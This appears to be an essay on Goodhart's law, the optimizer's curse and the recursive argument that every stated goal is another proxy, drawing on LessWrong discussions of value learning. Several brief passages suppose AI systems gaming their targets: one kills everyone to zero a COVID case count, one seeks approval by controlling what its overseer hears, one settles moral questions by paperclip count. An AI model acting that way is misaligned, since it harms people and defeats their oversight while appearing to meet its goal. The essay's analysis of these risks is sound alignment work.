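# Recursive Goodhart's Law and the Problem of Defining Optimization Without a Utility Function

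## What Goodhart's law says and what it assumes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once people or machines start working to raise the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s, and now appears in writing on schools, hospitals, science funding and artificial intelligence, usually as a warning. A recursive version, whose name comes from a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, adds that the goal itself, once someone writes it down, is probably another such measure. Judging that claim first requires understanding what the ordinary law assumes.

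### From monetary targets to school tests

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation, which they could not set directly, by controlling the quantity of money. Each bank picked a monetary aggregate (one way of totalling cash and deposits) that had so far moved steadily with national income, and tried to control that. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deeper analysis behind it.

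Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. This is a much stronger claim than Goodhart's own wording. Davies objects in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, yet the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections likewise stays a good measure of a campaign to end smallpox. On this reading, Goodhart was warning about proxies, which are quantities that people use in place of a goal because they are easier to state, measure or compute.

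For example, an education ministry wants well-educated pupils but cannot observe education directly, so it uses a test of 100 questions as a proxy. In the first year, the scores are informative. Then the ministry starts using them to admit pupils to good schools or to set teachers' pay. How well do the scores still measure education after that?

Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have given the law its usual abstract form. V is the true goal, U is the proxy for it, and some process pushes U upward. That process could be a person choosing from a list, a firm trying to earn a bonus, or an algorithm adjusting a machine. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, calls the push "optimization pressure". The law predicts that U will be a worse guide to V among the results of the push than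 it was before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses symbols to make the general point that a positive correlation between U and V across past outcomes does not imply that the policy with the highest expected U also has the highest expected V.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the adage combines. These mechanisms often occur at the same time.

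Test scores illustrate the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A score mixes what a pupil knows with luck, such as which questions came up, so picking the highest scorers partly selects for luck. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim accepts that this is unavoidable when the metric is fixed and imperfect and nothing limits the optimization.

In the *extremal* case, the link between score and education may hold over the range where someone has checked it but fail outside it. Between 40 and 80, a higher score may well reflect wider knowledge, but going from 97 to 100 may depend mostly on never misreading a question. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.

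In *causal* Goodhart, the person who relies on the proxy intervenes in the world in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher can raise test scores by drilling general test technique, which skips most of education, or by altering the marks, which changes only the scores.

In the *adversarial* case, someone with different aims responds to the proxy. If the ministry pays schools by average score, a school may keep its weakest pupils at home on test day. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter, at some cost, the data used in a published prediction formula. The more weight the formula gives an item, the more they gain by manipulating it.

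### The simplest case in numbers

When only the regressional mechanism is at work, we can calculate exactly how much damage selection does. Suppose education could be measured on the same scale as test scores, and that a score is education plus luck. Scores and education both follow bell curves with an average of 60, but the standard deviation is 10 for scores and 6 for education. Luck is independent of education and averages zero, with a standard deviation of 8, so the variances add correctly (36 + 64 = 100). The correlation r between score and education is then 6/10, or 0.6.

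Now standardize both, so that U and V count standard deviations above the average. For jointly Gaussian quantities, which is what two bell curves combined in this way produce, the relation is

V = rU + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is a standard bell-curve variable independent of U. Z averages zero whatever the score, so among pupils with score U = t the expected V is r times t.

A pupil with 90 marks is at t = 3. The expected V is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations of education, or 10.8 points above the mean, which puts the pupil's expected education at about 71, 19 points below the mark. Selecting for high marks still helps, because a pupil with 80 marks has an expected education of only about 67, and a pupil picked at random has 60. As long as r is positive, r × t rises with t, so stronger selection always raises expected education.

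Whether the test is still "a good measure" after such selection depends on what one means by the phrase. Among pupils who scored above 80, the correlation between score and education is only about 0.25, because the selection has removed most of the variation in scores and left most of the luck. A college that admits only these pupils will find that their scores barely predict how well they do there, and may conclude that the test is worthless, although the test is the reason its students are better than average. The popular wording of the law fits this case if it refers to the correlation among the selected pupils, but not if it means that choosing by the measure no longer helps.

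Much of this good behaviour comes from the bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens when the error in the proxy has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that huge errors are more common than equally huge successes. Past some point, more selection gains nothing, and in worse cases it lowers the expected value of the goal. Suppose the machine that marks the tests gives 100 to one pupil in a thousand at random. On the numbers above, about one pupil in 30,000 earns a perfect score. Of every 31 pupils with a perfect score, 30 got it because of the fault. The group's average education is about 60.5, so the ministry would have done far better to pick pupils who scored 80.

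So a proxy can be imperfect without being dangerous to optimize. The danger depends on how its errors are distributed at extreme values and on whether anyone is tampering with the relationship between U and V. Data from ordinary conditions are poor evidence about either.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional shortfall the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, neither too high nor too low on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, because choosing the highest favours estimates that erred upward.

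In their simplest example, every option is truly worth zero and the estimates have independent bell-curve errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the figures: the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. Equal options are the worst case, because their estimates differ only by error. With the school numbers, the top scorer among ten pupils will have a score of about 75.4 and an education of about 65.5, on average. Choosing that pupil gains 5.5 points of education over a random pick, but the pupil's education is nearly 10 points lower than the score suggests.

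Ben-Haim gives the general proof in three lines. Here, "the pick" means the option with the highest estimate, and "the best" means the option with the highest true value.

1. The pick's true value is no higher than the best's, so the pick's estimate exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best's true value.
2. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best's estimate, so that second gap is at least the error in the best's estimate.
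3. The error in the best's estimate averages zero, so the average disappointment is zero or more.

The proof does not assume a normal distribution, and it does not show that the choice was a mistake. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what one will get, which can occur even when the decision is good.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values that one holds before seeing the estimates. In the school example, this means lowering the 90 to 71 in advance, which removes the disappointment on average. The remedy can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, but it leaves the ranking unchanged when all are equally noisy and the prior treats the options alike. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong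 post, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have labels scrambled by dice, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine contains 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the 60 gets five fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds. The remedy depends on having a good prior, and Ben-Haim asks where that prior should come from.

### Rankings, utilities and gambles

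So far V has been a number, which is already a substantial assumption. A weaker assumption is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better. For example, a parent may rank an excellent education above a middling one, and a middling one above a poor one, without being able to say by how much.

A ranking alone cannot support the calculation above, because it does not determine averages. Suppose one school gives every pupil a middling education, while another gives half its pupils an excellent one and half a poor one. The schools have the same average if the three levels are scored 0, 1 and 2, but the second school has a higher average if they are scored 0, 1 and 10. Both scorings preserve the parent's ranking, so "the expected V is r times t" has a definite meaning only once the spacing between the scores is fixed.

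A utility function settles it. This is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that also fixes how gambles between them rank. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when one exists. Their theorem starts from a person's ranking of gambles and asks four things of it:

- the person can compare any two gambles;
- the comparisons never run in a circle;
- if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as it;
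- mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses their order.

If the ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that one gamble ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The parent's preferences between gambles determine how far apart the utilities are. We can set the utility of a poor education at 0 and that of an excellent one at 1. If the parent is indifferent between a certain middling education and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an excellent one and a 30 per cent chance of a poor one, then the middling education has utility 0.7.

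If u is a utility function for someone's preferences, so is a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Switching between these functions doesn't change how the sizes of two steps compare, so we can say that the step from poor to middling is more than twice the step from middling to excellent. Calling one outcome twice as good as another requires choosing a zero, and saying that a process has gained forty units of utility requires choosing a unit. The school example used the pupils' average as the zero and their standard deviation as the unit.

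### Two assumptions

The law first assumes that V exists. The theorem turns suitable preferences into numbers, but someone must have those preferences first. Manheim and Garrabrant write the true goal as a function that gives every state of the world a number. Smith and Winkler assume less, defining "true value" as the figure an analysis would reach with unlimited time and money. On a page that Ben-Haim reproduces, they also report an earlier objection by Tani, who disliked calling a quantity "true" when it depends on what the decision maker happens to know. The school example needed an invented 100-point scale of education before anyone could calculate how far the test fell short of it, and according to the recursive argument, every such scale is another test.

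The second assumption is that "optimize" has a clear meaning and that optimization can be stronger or weaker. This seems reasonable when a ministry picks pupils from a list. Taking the best of ten is stronger optimization than taking the best of three, and its strength could be measured by how rare such a good result would be without selection. A school that rewrites its lessons over several years to raise its scores is also optimizing the proxy, but it isn't picking from a list, and it is much less clear how to put a number on the strength of its optimization.

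## The argument that every stated standard is another proxy

The recursive argument comes from a Tumblr post by nostalgebraist. Kaj Sotala (2020) quoted its first four paragraphs on LessWrong on 26 August, in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, which drew 27 comments.

The post begins with an odd difficulty. People who know Goodhart's law tend to agree that falling foul of it is bad, and that it is wiser to act in ways that are less exposed to it. But nostalgebraist found it hard to explain why to anyone who didn't already agree. The explanation always reaches a point where one has to say that the results are worse. That takes a standard for judging results, and on a close enough look every standard of this kind turns out to have "Goodhart problems of its own". In steps:

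1. To show that optimizing a proxy is bad, one has to show that it leads to worse results than something else would have.
2. Calling results worse requires a standard that ranks them.
3. Any standard that someone states explicitly has Goodhart problems of its own. If people push on it hard enough, it too will come apart from whatever it was meant to capture.
4. So the demonstration relies on the very thing it warns against. It treats one stated standard as the real target in order to show that stated standards make bad targets.

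The law can still be true if all four steps hold. A minister could accept them and still refuse to pay teachers by test scores, but would have no way to justify the refusal to a colleague who likes test scores.

### Alice and Bob

Sometimes only a formal example will persuade, and nostalgebraist describes what one would look like. Alice follows a cautious rule of thumb that she hasn't derived from any calculation. Bob computes the best action according to his model of the world. Alice wins $X and Bob wins a smaller sum, $Y, so Bob's strategy is objectively worse.

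Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to invest. Bob's model predicts that one company's shares will triple, so he puts everything into them. Alice spreads her money over twenty companies, because she never keeps much in one place. Bob's model left out a lawsuit, and a year later Alice has $1,080 and Bob has $300.

The example shows that when Bob optimized a proxy, the return his model predicted, it diverged from the return he got. But if $300 is worse than $1,080 because more dollars are always better, then there is a function, dollars, that both of them should maximize. Bob can then accept the whole story and still have no reason to stop maximizing. He will conclude that his model left out lawsuits, add them, and compute the optimum again, and if spreading the money earns more on average, he will spread it.

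Alice could answer that dollars are only a proxy too, since people can get rich in ways that ruin the rest of their lives. But then the $780 between them wouldn't prove she did better. Her example can persuade Bob only if he accepts dollars as the standard without question, and she wanted to teach him that every such standard is open to question.

Alice might try to avoid talking about results. Charlie Steiner, commenting under Sotala's post, observed that people often expect a plan to go badly because of the kind of plan it is, without evaluating its consequences, and called this "a sort of useful insanity". Someone who has watched several grand schemes collapse may distrust the next one before examining it. This explains how Alice can hold her view without having a standard in mind, but it won't convince Bob. He will ask how such schemes have turned out in the past, and to answer him she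 has to count successes and failures.

### Two proxies of different quality

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, wrote in a comment under Sotala's post that when someone points to a "true goal" and a "proxy", they have probably written down two proxies, one better than the other. This reading explains why the law is called "recursive".

The school example did this with its invented scale of education. A ministry that wanted to use the scale would have to say what earns a point. It might settle on a week of interviews and practical tasks, marked by people who have never met the pupil. That would probably be a far better measure than 100 questions, but schools would soon coach pupils for the interviews.

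Demski saw two ways to proceed. One can keep writing down ever more faithful proxies, or one can "admit defeat" and try to manage without an explicitly written function. He agreed with a critic that nostalgebraist's post asserts without argument that every stated standard has Goodhart problems, but he thought the claim was true. He identified it with the value specification problem in AI alignment, which is the problem of writing down what people want in a form that a machine could safely pursue.

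The "probably" in his gloss matters because the support for the third step is mostly a long run of failed attempts. That record is decent evidence, though not proof, that the next attempt will fail too, and it applies more to ambitious standards such as "a good education" than to modest ones such as "the bridge is still standing".

### How much the argument claims

It is easy to slide between three claims here:

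- Every measurable standard is a proxy. Whatever people can count, or read off an instrument, stands in for something else.
- Every stateable standard is a proxy. This also covers definitions that nobody could measure, such as "the number of pupils who truly understand fractions".
- There is no true goal at all for the proxies to stand in for.

The claim about measurable standards is the easiest to support and hardly depends on the recursive argument. Measuring instruments produce errors, and Manheim and Garrabrant add that an inexact metric must diverge from the goal at extreme values. This reasoning would give no grounds for distrusting an exact metric if somebody found one.

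Extending the argument from measurable standards to stateable ones requires the third step in full. People mostly defend that step by pointing to human limits. Dagon, another commenter under Sotala's post, assumed that a true goal exists but thought it might have "millions or billions of terms", with only part of it specified in any actual person and not even that part fully open to introspection. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, describes a similar dilemma for decision theory. A utility function that is sensitive to everything people care about is too complicated to write down and use, while a function of a few things, such as money, is easy to write down but leaves out most of what matters. Neth's main argument, like Dagon's, takes for granted that some outcomes really are better than others. So one can believe that a true goal exists and that nobody will ever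 state it.

The four steps concern what people can state and what they can show, so none of them supports the claim that there is no true goal. The claim even fits badly with the third step, because a standard has a Goodhart problem, in the ordinary sense, when it diverges from a goal, and that requires a goal to exist. The post raises this difficulty with the question of how a metric's failure to capture the true target could be the problem "unless there is some true target".

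The strongest claim therefore needs a separate argument, and Manheim began one in the same thread with the example of a young child in a candy store who has one dollar and wants everything. No metric for choosing what to buy will make the child happy, and the child will throw a tantrum whatever they pick. Manheim says that the child's desires aren't coherent, and that until someone fixes this, the problem isn't really Goodhart's law, only being bad at deciding what one wants. The recursive argument doesn't establish whether adults' values resemble the child's.

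### A goal that is definite but impossible to measure

Brendan Long noticed the skipped step. He understood Goodhart's law to be about the difficulty of specifying a measurable target that matches one's goal, which doesn't imply that the goal is unclear. Long imagined picking a COVID-19 charity for its success in reducing official case numbers. The charity could spend all its money on bribing people not to report cases, or on making tests harder to get. An AI with the same target could hit it perfectly by killing everyone. Yet Long knows he wants fewer actual cases, achieved by a method that passes "a filter defined by my brain".

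Sotala replied that fewer cases is probably not Long's ultimate goal either. People want fewer cases in order to prevent deaths or help society, and anyone who keeps asking what each goal is for is likely to reach one that isn't well defined. For example, official cases stand in for actual cases, which stand in for deaths and lasting illness, since few people would mind a strain of the virus that did no harm. Preventing deaths matters because lives are worth living, and a policy that prevented them by keeping everyone indoors for ten years would defeat that purpose. Most people would get stuck trying to write down what makes a life worth living.

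Long's filter is meant to deal with cases like the ten years indoors, but it leaves that part of the standard unwritten. Given "a method I would approve of," the charity knows whom to ask but has nothing to check a plan against before asking. And once the charity works for Long's approval, it has a reason to control what he hears. He could insist on the approval he would give if he had full and honest information, but then somebody has to write down what counts as full and honest. Long still hasn't stated the part of his goal that might not be a proxy, and the part he has stated looks like one.

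I think Long's objection works against the inference from "nobody can measure it" to "it doesn't exist", but not against the claim that every stated standard is another proxy.

Long also doesn't need to know where Sotala's chain ends to say that the charity did badly. The bribes fail by every standard in the chain except the official figures, because they do nothing to reduce actual cases or deaths, or to improve anybody's quality of life.

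### An exam that only able students can game

A commenter called betulaster accepted that the stated goal is a proxy but denied that this makes it unsafe. As a student, betulaster had passed exams by studying circulated question banks and past papers to see which topics each professor liked to set. Betulaster felt like a fake and eventually confessed to one of the professors, who replied that most students study this way. He said that a well-made exam can be cheated on, but only by someone intelligent enough to have passed it fairly.

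The professor wants an exam on which every available way of getting a high U requires a high V. Goodhart's law doesn't rule this out. The ministry's test went wrong because there were easy ways to raise scores, such as drilling test technique or altering the marks. If every way to pass requires knowing the subject, pressure to pass leads people to learn it. The third step is false if it means that every standard will fail under the pressure it actually meets, because this kind of exam is a counterexample.

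The step holds in a weaker form, as a claim about what happens under enough pressure of any kind. The professor's guarantee covers only the ways of passing that he considered, which don't include bribing the marker. It also covers only passing, so two students competing for the top mark may be competing mainly on speed. To know that the exam is well made, the professor must also compare it with some idea of what it is to know probability. That idea can't be "able to pass fairly", since that refers back to the exam.

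In *Why Agent Foundations*, John Wentworth argues that some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that holds up however hard anyone optimizes against it. One example is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, no analysis of the first quantity will reveal anything about the second. A commenter questioned whether one example is enough to judge the chances of escaping Goodhart's law, and suggested looking at a range of examples. A True Name for education, or for a life worth living, would refute the third step, but mutual information gives little indication of whether either has one.

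### Measuring the output itself

Davies, who earlier used the thermostat and smallpox to argue that some targets remain good measures, would deny that every stated standard is a proxy. "An output is an output," he writes in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. If a campaign counts the thing it cares about, the count may be inaccurate, but Davies regards that as a different problem from Goodhart's law. He treats inputs the same way, because people also care directly about costs, which they want to keep low. In his view, only the intermediate measures are proxies, and only they can be gamed. He thinks "teaching to the test" should be called "not testing the right thing".

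Some history supports his view. Goodhart advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which Davies calls the birth of modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can't have thought that all targets are self-defeating.

Readers of the essay questioned both of his favourite examples. One pointed out that nobody can measure the number of smallpox cases, only the number detected or reported. An official can lower the number detected by testing less, and the number reported by frightening the people who report, which is the same problem as Long's corrupt charity. The same reader called the consumer price index "an indirect and imperfect measure of anything", and saw good reason not to let a central bank compile the figures it is judged by. Another suggested that the link between two per cent inflation and a good economy may itself be collapsing because inflation is used as a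 target.

That last suggestion is Sotala's chain in a different setting. Inflation is an output for a central bank because the law holds the bank responsible for it, but for the rest of the country, steady prices are a means to something else. What counts as an output seems to depend on whose job one is describing. The chain stops at inflation because a legislature decided to stop it there. That decision may well be sensible, but it doesn't make steady prices people's ultimate goal.

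Davies's treatment of inputs has the same difficulty. His inputs include things as hard to measure as public trust and goodwill. If they have to include everything a vaccination campaign might use up or damage, the output and inputs together are a full account of what matters, which, according to the recursive argument, no one can write.

His distinction is still useful for managers. "Fewer smallpox cases" is a much better goal for a campaign than "more vaccine doses given". Davies wants managers to specify the output and the resources and leave the rest to the people doing the work, though he admits that hardly anyone has staff they can trust that completely.

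### An earlier argument from the optimizer's curse

Gordon Worley wrote in the LessWrong thread that an earlier post had made "exactly the same point" a year before and met some resistance. That post, *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, starts from the optimizer's curse, which means that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. An AI that chooses actions by some observable measure of human values will favour actions that the measure overrates. Worley doubted that optimizing the values directly would help, because people have access to them only through observation.

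Sotala thought this was a different argument. Both writers warn against optimizing any target too aggressively, but nostalgebraist doesn't mention the optimizer's curse, which Worley's post relies on. The curse requires measurement error, and there is none when someone compares Alice's and Bob's winnings, because both can be counted to the cent. One can still doubt whether dollars are the right standard. Worley's argument assumes there is a target that we observe with noise, so it supports the claim that every measurable standard is a proxy but doesn't address doubts about the target itself.

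Commenters on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* doubted that its argument depended on the curse. One imagined an AI that can tell which of two options is better according to some function, but never estimates how good either is. It forms no expectations, so outcomes can't fall short of them. Yet it would take the same actions as an ordinary AI, and giving it the wrong function would be just as dangerous. Worley suspected that something like the curse also applies when an AI only ranks options, but knew of no proof.

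Worley's childhood provides an example that doesn't depend on the curse. At 11 or 12, Worley became obsessed with efficiency in order to have time to do more in life, and worked on where to store the milk and how to hold the spoon to save perhaps a minute at breakfast. Worley gave it up a couple of years later, having gained little and found that things that had once been fun now felt like work. As Sotala pointed out, Worley seems to have known all along that the saving was about a minute, so a biased estimate can't explain the mistake. Worley had pursued saving time instead of what the time was for, which is much closer to nostalgebraist's worry.

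### Whether the regress is vicious

A regress is vicious if nobody can complete the first step without completing all the later ones. If everyone must borrow a dollar before lending one, no one will get a dollar. Other regresses are harmless because each step is complete in itself and merely allows another. For example, every whole number has a successor.

We can show that someone did worse by a given standard without appealing to a further one. Suppose a school spends a year drilling test technique, and its pupils then do worse in the week of interviews than they would have after ordinary lessons. Judged by the interviews, the drilling left the pupils worse off, and this stays true even if the interviews leave something out or someone later invents a better assessment. It isn't possible to judge the drilling without any standard at all, but neither the ministry nor Alice needs to.

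I think nostalgebraist therefore overstates what Alice concedes. When she says that she did better than Bob, she commits herself to ranking $1,080 above $300, but not to the view that the outcome with the most dollars is the best one possible. A standard can be reliable over the range where someone uses it and absurd far outside it, as we would expect from the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Neth uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a state of the world is a list of features, resources are limited, and the proxy leaves some features out. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because reducing an omitted feature frees resources to increase one that the proxy counts.

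Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the true value is x + y. The best reachable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone raises x to about 4.25 but leaves no beauty. If x and y both start at 3, this lowers the true value from 6 to about 4.25. If they both start at 2, it raises the true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, so optimizing an incomplete proxy can still be better than doing nothing.

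The sum x + y is another stated true goal, but the bad result doesn't depend on it. Neth proves that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than at the start if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every reachable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The proof requires only a preference ordering, which may be incomplete. Alice could say that any reachable world without beauty is worse than the present one, without saying how much beauty is worth or which world is best. If Bob took her remark as an instruction, he would preserve a token amount of beauty and otherwise carry on as before, but the remark would still be a correct judgment of where he was heading.

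This difference between judging by a standard and aiming at it makes the third step much weaker. Standards run into Goodhart problems when somebody optimizes for them, and people can judge by a standard without optimizing for it. Machine learning depends on this. As Demski remarked under Sotala's post, the aim there is to "generalize well", meaning to do well on cases the system has not seen, and people can only ever give proxies for that. So engineers train a system on one set of examples and score it on a held-back set. The held-back score is a proxy too, but it stays informative as long as nobody trains on those examples or uses them to choose the best of a thousand candidates. After that, the engineers need a fresh set. People who turn every new standard for judging into the next target do face a regress, because they lose a standard each time.

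Relative comparisons reach a limit when the standards disagree. A long lockdown may do well on deaths and badly on almost everything that makes life enjoyable. It is then fair to ask for a further standard, but people who don't share one may have no way to settle the question. Dagon, unlike nostalgebraist, had never found it hard to explain how Goodhart's law might apply to a particular metric, perhaps because the people in those conversations already agreed on what a bad result would look like.

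Demski's talk of better and worse proxies needs some care for the same reason. If everything anyone writes down is a proxy, it is unclear what makes one proxy better than another. Someone who doubts that there is a true goal can't answer that the better proxy is closer to it. A more modest answer is that the interviews are better than the 100 questions if people who get to know a pupil agree with the interviews whenever the two methods disagree about that pupil. Quality then depends on who is judging and what they come to think, which can change. Demski allows for this. He sees nothing wrong with writing down a function that roughly represents one's preferences, but thinks the risk lies in keeping it after those preferences have changed.

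## Stating the law when there is no true goal

*Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts by Charlie Steiner, argues that humans have no true goal. This is a stronger claim than saying that every stated standard is a proxy, which still allows for a true goal that is out of reach. The sequence is about value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that work out what people value. Steiner set out to describe designs that escape Goodhart's law, but came to think the description was turning into nonsense, because the law compares the AI's goal U with a human goal V, and humans have no V.

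People still value things in the ordinary sense. Steiner denies that each person contains a single function over states of the world that is fixed before anyone interprets the person and makes any departure from it a mistake. In a later comment, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, Steiner repeats that extracting values from a human is "a theory-laden act of inference". It depends on decisions such as where the person ends and what to do when they say different things at different times.

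Steiner's rival readings of a person pose a bigger problem than a choice of units. Neth points out that a theory of proxy failure can start from a family of utility functions that differ only in zero point and unit, instead of one true function. But all the functions in that family rank any two gambles the same way, while Steiner's readings can rank them differently.

### One person at two times of day

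Suppose Maria says every morning that she wants to be asleep by eleven. Every night at eleven she says she wants to watch another episode, and four nights out of five she does. If a program that controls her television is supposed to do what she wants, should it switch the set off at eleven?

Steiner lists five choices that any inference of values has to make, and each of them can change the answer.

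The program must choose which state of the environment to learn from. Accurate data collected at breakfast suggest that Maria wants sleep, but accurate data collected on the sofa suggest that she wants television.

It must also choose which physical system counts as Maria. She has installed an app on her phone that reminds her to go to bed at eleven. If the app is part of her, as a diary might be part of someone's memory, then one part of her is calling for bed while another part asks for one more episode. Otherwise, the reminder is just a noise she ignores.

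The inferred goal also depends on the *method of inference*. One common model treats people as utility maximizers who make random mistakes, with mistakes exponentially rarer the more utility they lose. The odds of choosing one option over another are then e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in utility and β is how reliably the person chooses. Maria's odds are 4 to 1 for television, so βΔ = ln 4, or about 1.39, and under this model she prefers television. This model can't represent someone who makes the same mistake on most nights. A model in which tired people are bad at following their long-term plans can, and under that model the morning statement is the better evidence. *Humans interpreting humans* mentions that nearly everyone makes an assumption of this kind about people who are drunk.

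If the program finds both preferences, it needs a way to resolve the conflict. It could put the morning preference above the night one, or allow one episode as a compromise.

Finally, it has to *extrapolate* to situations Maria has never faced. Suppose someone invents a pill that replaces a night's sleep. If in the morning she wanted to be asleep by eleven, the pill changes nothing. If she wanted to be rested, it removes her only reason to stop watching.

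So two programs could have identical recordings of Maria's life, yet one would switch off the television while the other queued up the next episode. Steiner makes the same point about a reluctant addict. One can say that the addict wants heroin, or that the addict doesn't want it, without disputing any of the facts.

Steiner argues that giving Maria one set of preferences for mornings, another for nights, and a further preference about which should win does not solve the problem, because it recurs within each setting. People do want different things in different surroundings, and a program can check the clock, but even on a single evening Maria's answer may depend on how her flatmate words the question. Building her overall values out of smaller, local ones only helps if the smallest can be inferred directly from her behavior, and nobody acts like a perfect maximizer at any scale.

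### Why watching for longer doesn't help

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2017 that no amount of behaviour reveals what someone wants unless one already knows something about how good they are at getting it. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which assigns numbers to what happens, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees at most the agent's policy π and has to find p and R such that p(R) = π.

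Take Maria's entire policy, including everything she says. Let R give 1 point to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. At least three explanations now fit her perfectly:

- She is a perfect maximizer of R.
- Her reward function is −R, the opposite of R, and she is a perfect minimizer of it. She wants the reverse of everything she does and fails every time.
- She is indifferent to reward. Her planner produces the same policy whatever reward function it is given, so her reward function could be anything.

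All three descriptions of her predict the same action in every situation, so no test of her behaviour can separate them. But they differ on how to help her. If she is a maximizer, she needs no help. If she is a minimizer, she would benefit if someone thwarted everything she tried to do. If she is indifferent, her behaviour gives no guidance on how to help.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones either. Given the sensible account of Maria, with her actual wants and weaknesses, a computer can calculate her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into R. The absurd explanations are therefore never much more complex than the sensible one. They may well be simpler, because they don't have to specify which of her actions were mistakes.

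Something other than behaviour has to determine which preferences count as the true ones. *Learning (meta-)preferences* discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI assists a person whom it models as knowing the true reward function and trying to maximize it. Because real people say one thing and do another, the AI could legitimately conclude that the true preferences are the ones they state or the ones their actions reveal, and the design gives it no basis for choosing between them.

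*Humans interpreting humans* suggests getting the missing assumptions from the way people already read each other. Almost everyone would say that a man who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you. With enough assumptions like this, one can tell a bias from a preference. Anchoring (letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate) looks like a bias in a human because nobody can make sense of wanting it. This approach is probably the best way to get an answer most people would accept, but it doesn't show that people's shared way of reading one another is correct.

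### Everything maximizes something

The trick that produced R works on any system, whatever it does. A stone on a hillside perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 point if the stone stays put when nothing pushes it, or rolls when something does. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the claim that it "has a utility function" unless we limit which functions count.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem sets conditions that a person's preferences can fail to meet, but those conditions exclude nothing until someone fixes what counts as an outcome. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap his apple for an orange, then another penny to swap back, and carries on all afternoon. If the outcomes are just "apple" and "orange", his preferences are circular and break the conditions, but if they include "an orange, just after holding an apple", he may simply like swapping, which the conditions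 allow. Saying that he has a utility function becomes informative when we also limit the function, for instance by requiring that it depend only on the fruit and money he ends up with.

Steiner proposes a limit based on prediction. A preference is "competent" if treating the person as having it helps predict what they do across a wide range of situations. One might score a model of a person by the bits it saves in predicting them, minus the bits needed to write it down. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for this score, because the absurd explanations predict equally well and are about as short. Without some restriction, the highest-scoring model might imply that people wanted whatever they did, or that they want to obey the laws of physics. Steiner considers only models that are "agent-shaped", but concedes that the definition of this set is still "somewhat magical".

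### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual law Absolute Goodhart because it compares the AI's values with fixed human ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses this form. Its warning that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance assumes that the developer has a single utility function, whose value starts to fall at that point.

Relative Goodhart replaces "the proxy" with one model of human values and "the true values" with other models, especially those that seem obvious when people discuss values. The law then reads: *putting pressure on the world to make it extremely good according to one way of inferring human values often makes it bad according to other ways of inferring them.* As Steiner stresses in the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, the divergence is between sets of inferred values, and there is no further set that they are all meant to match.

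On easy problems, the two versions lead to the same conclusion. Some trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces. Anyone would say the trainers wanted a clean pool. A model in which they wanted a pool full of shredded trash would be terrible at predicting anything else they did. Because all the sensible models give the same answer here, we can talk as if there were a V without introducing any error.

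The absolute version has trouble describing some kinds of bad behaviour that appear in harder problems. Steiner imagines an AI that settles every evenly balanced moral question by picking whichever answer leads to more paperclips. People are torn on each question, so no single decision goes against what they want, but most would object to settling questions that way.

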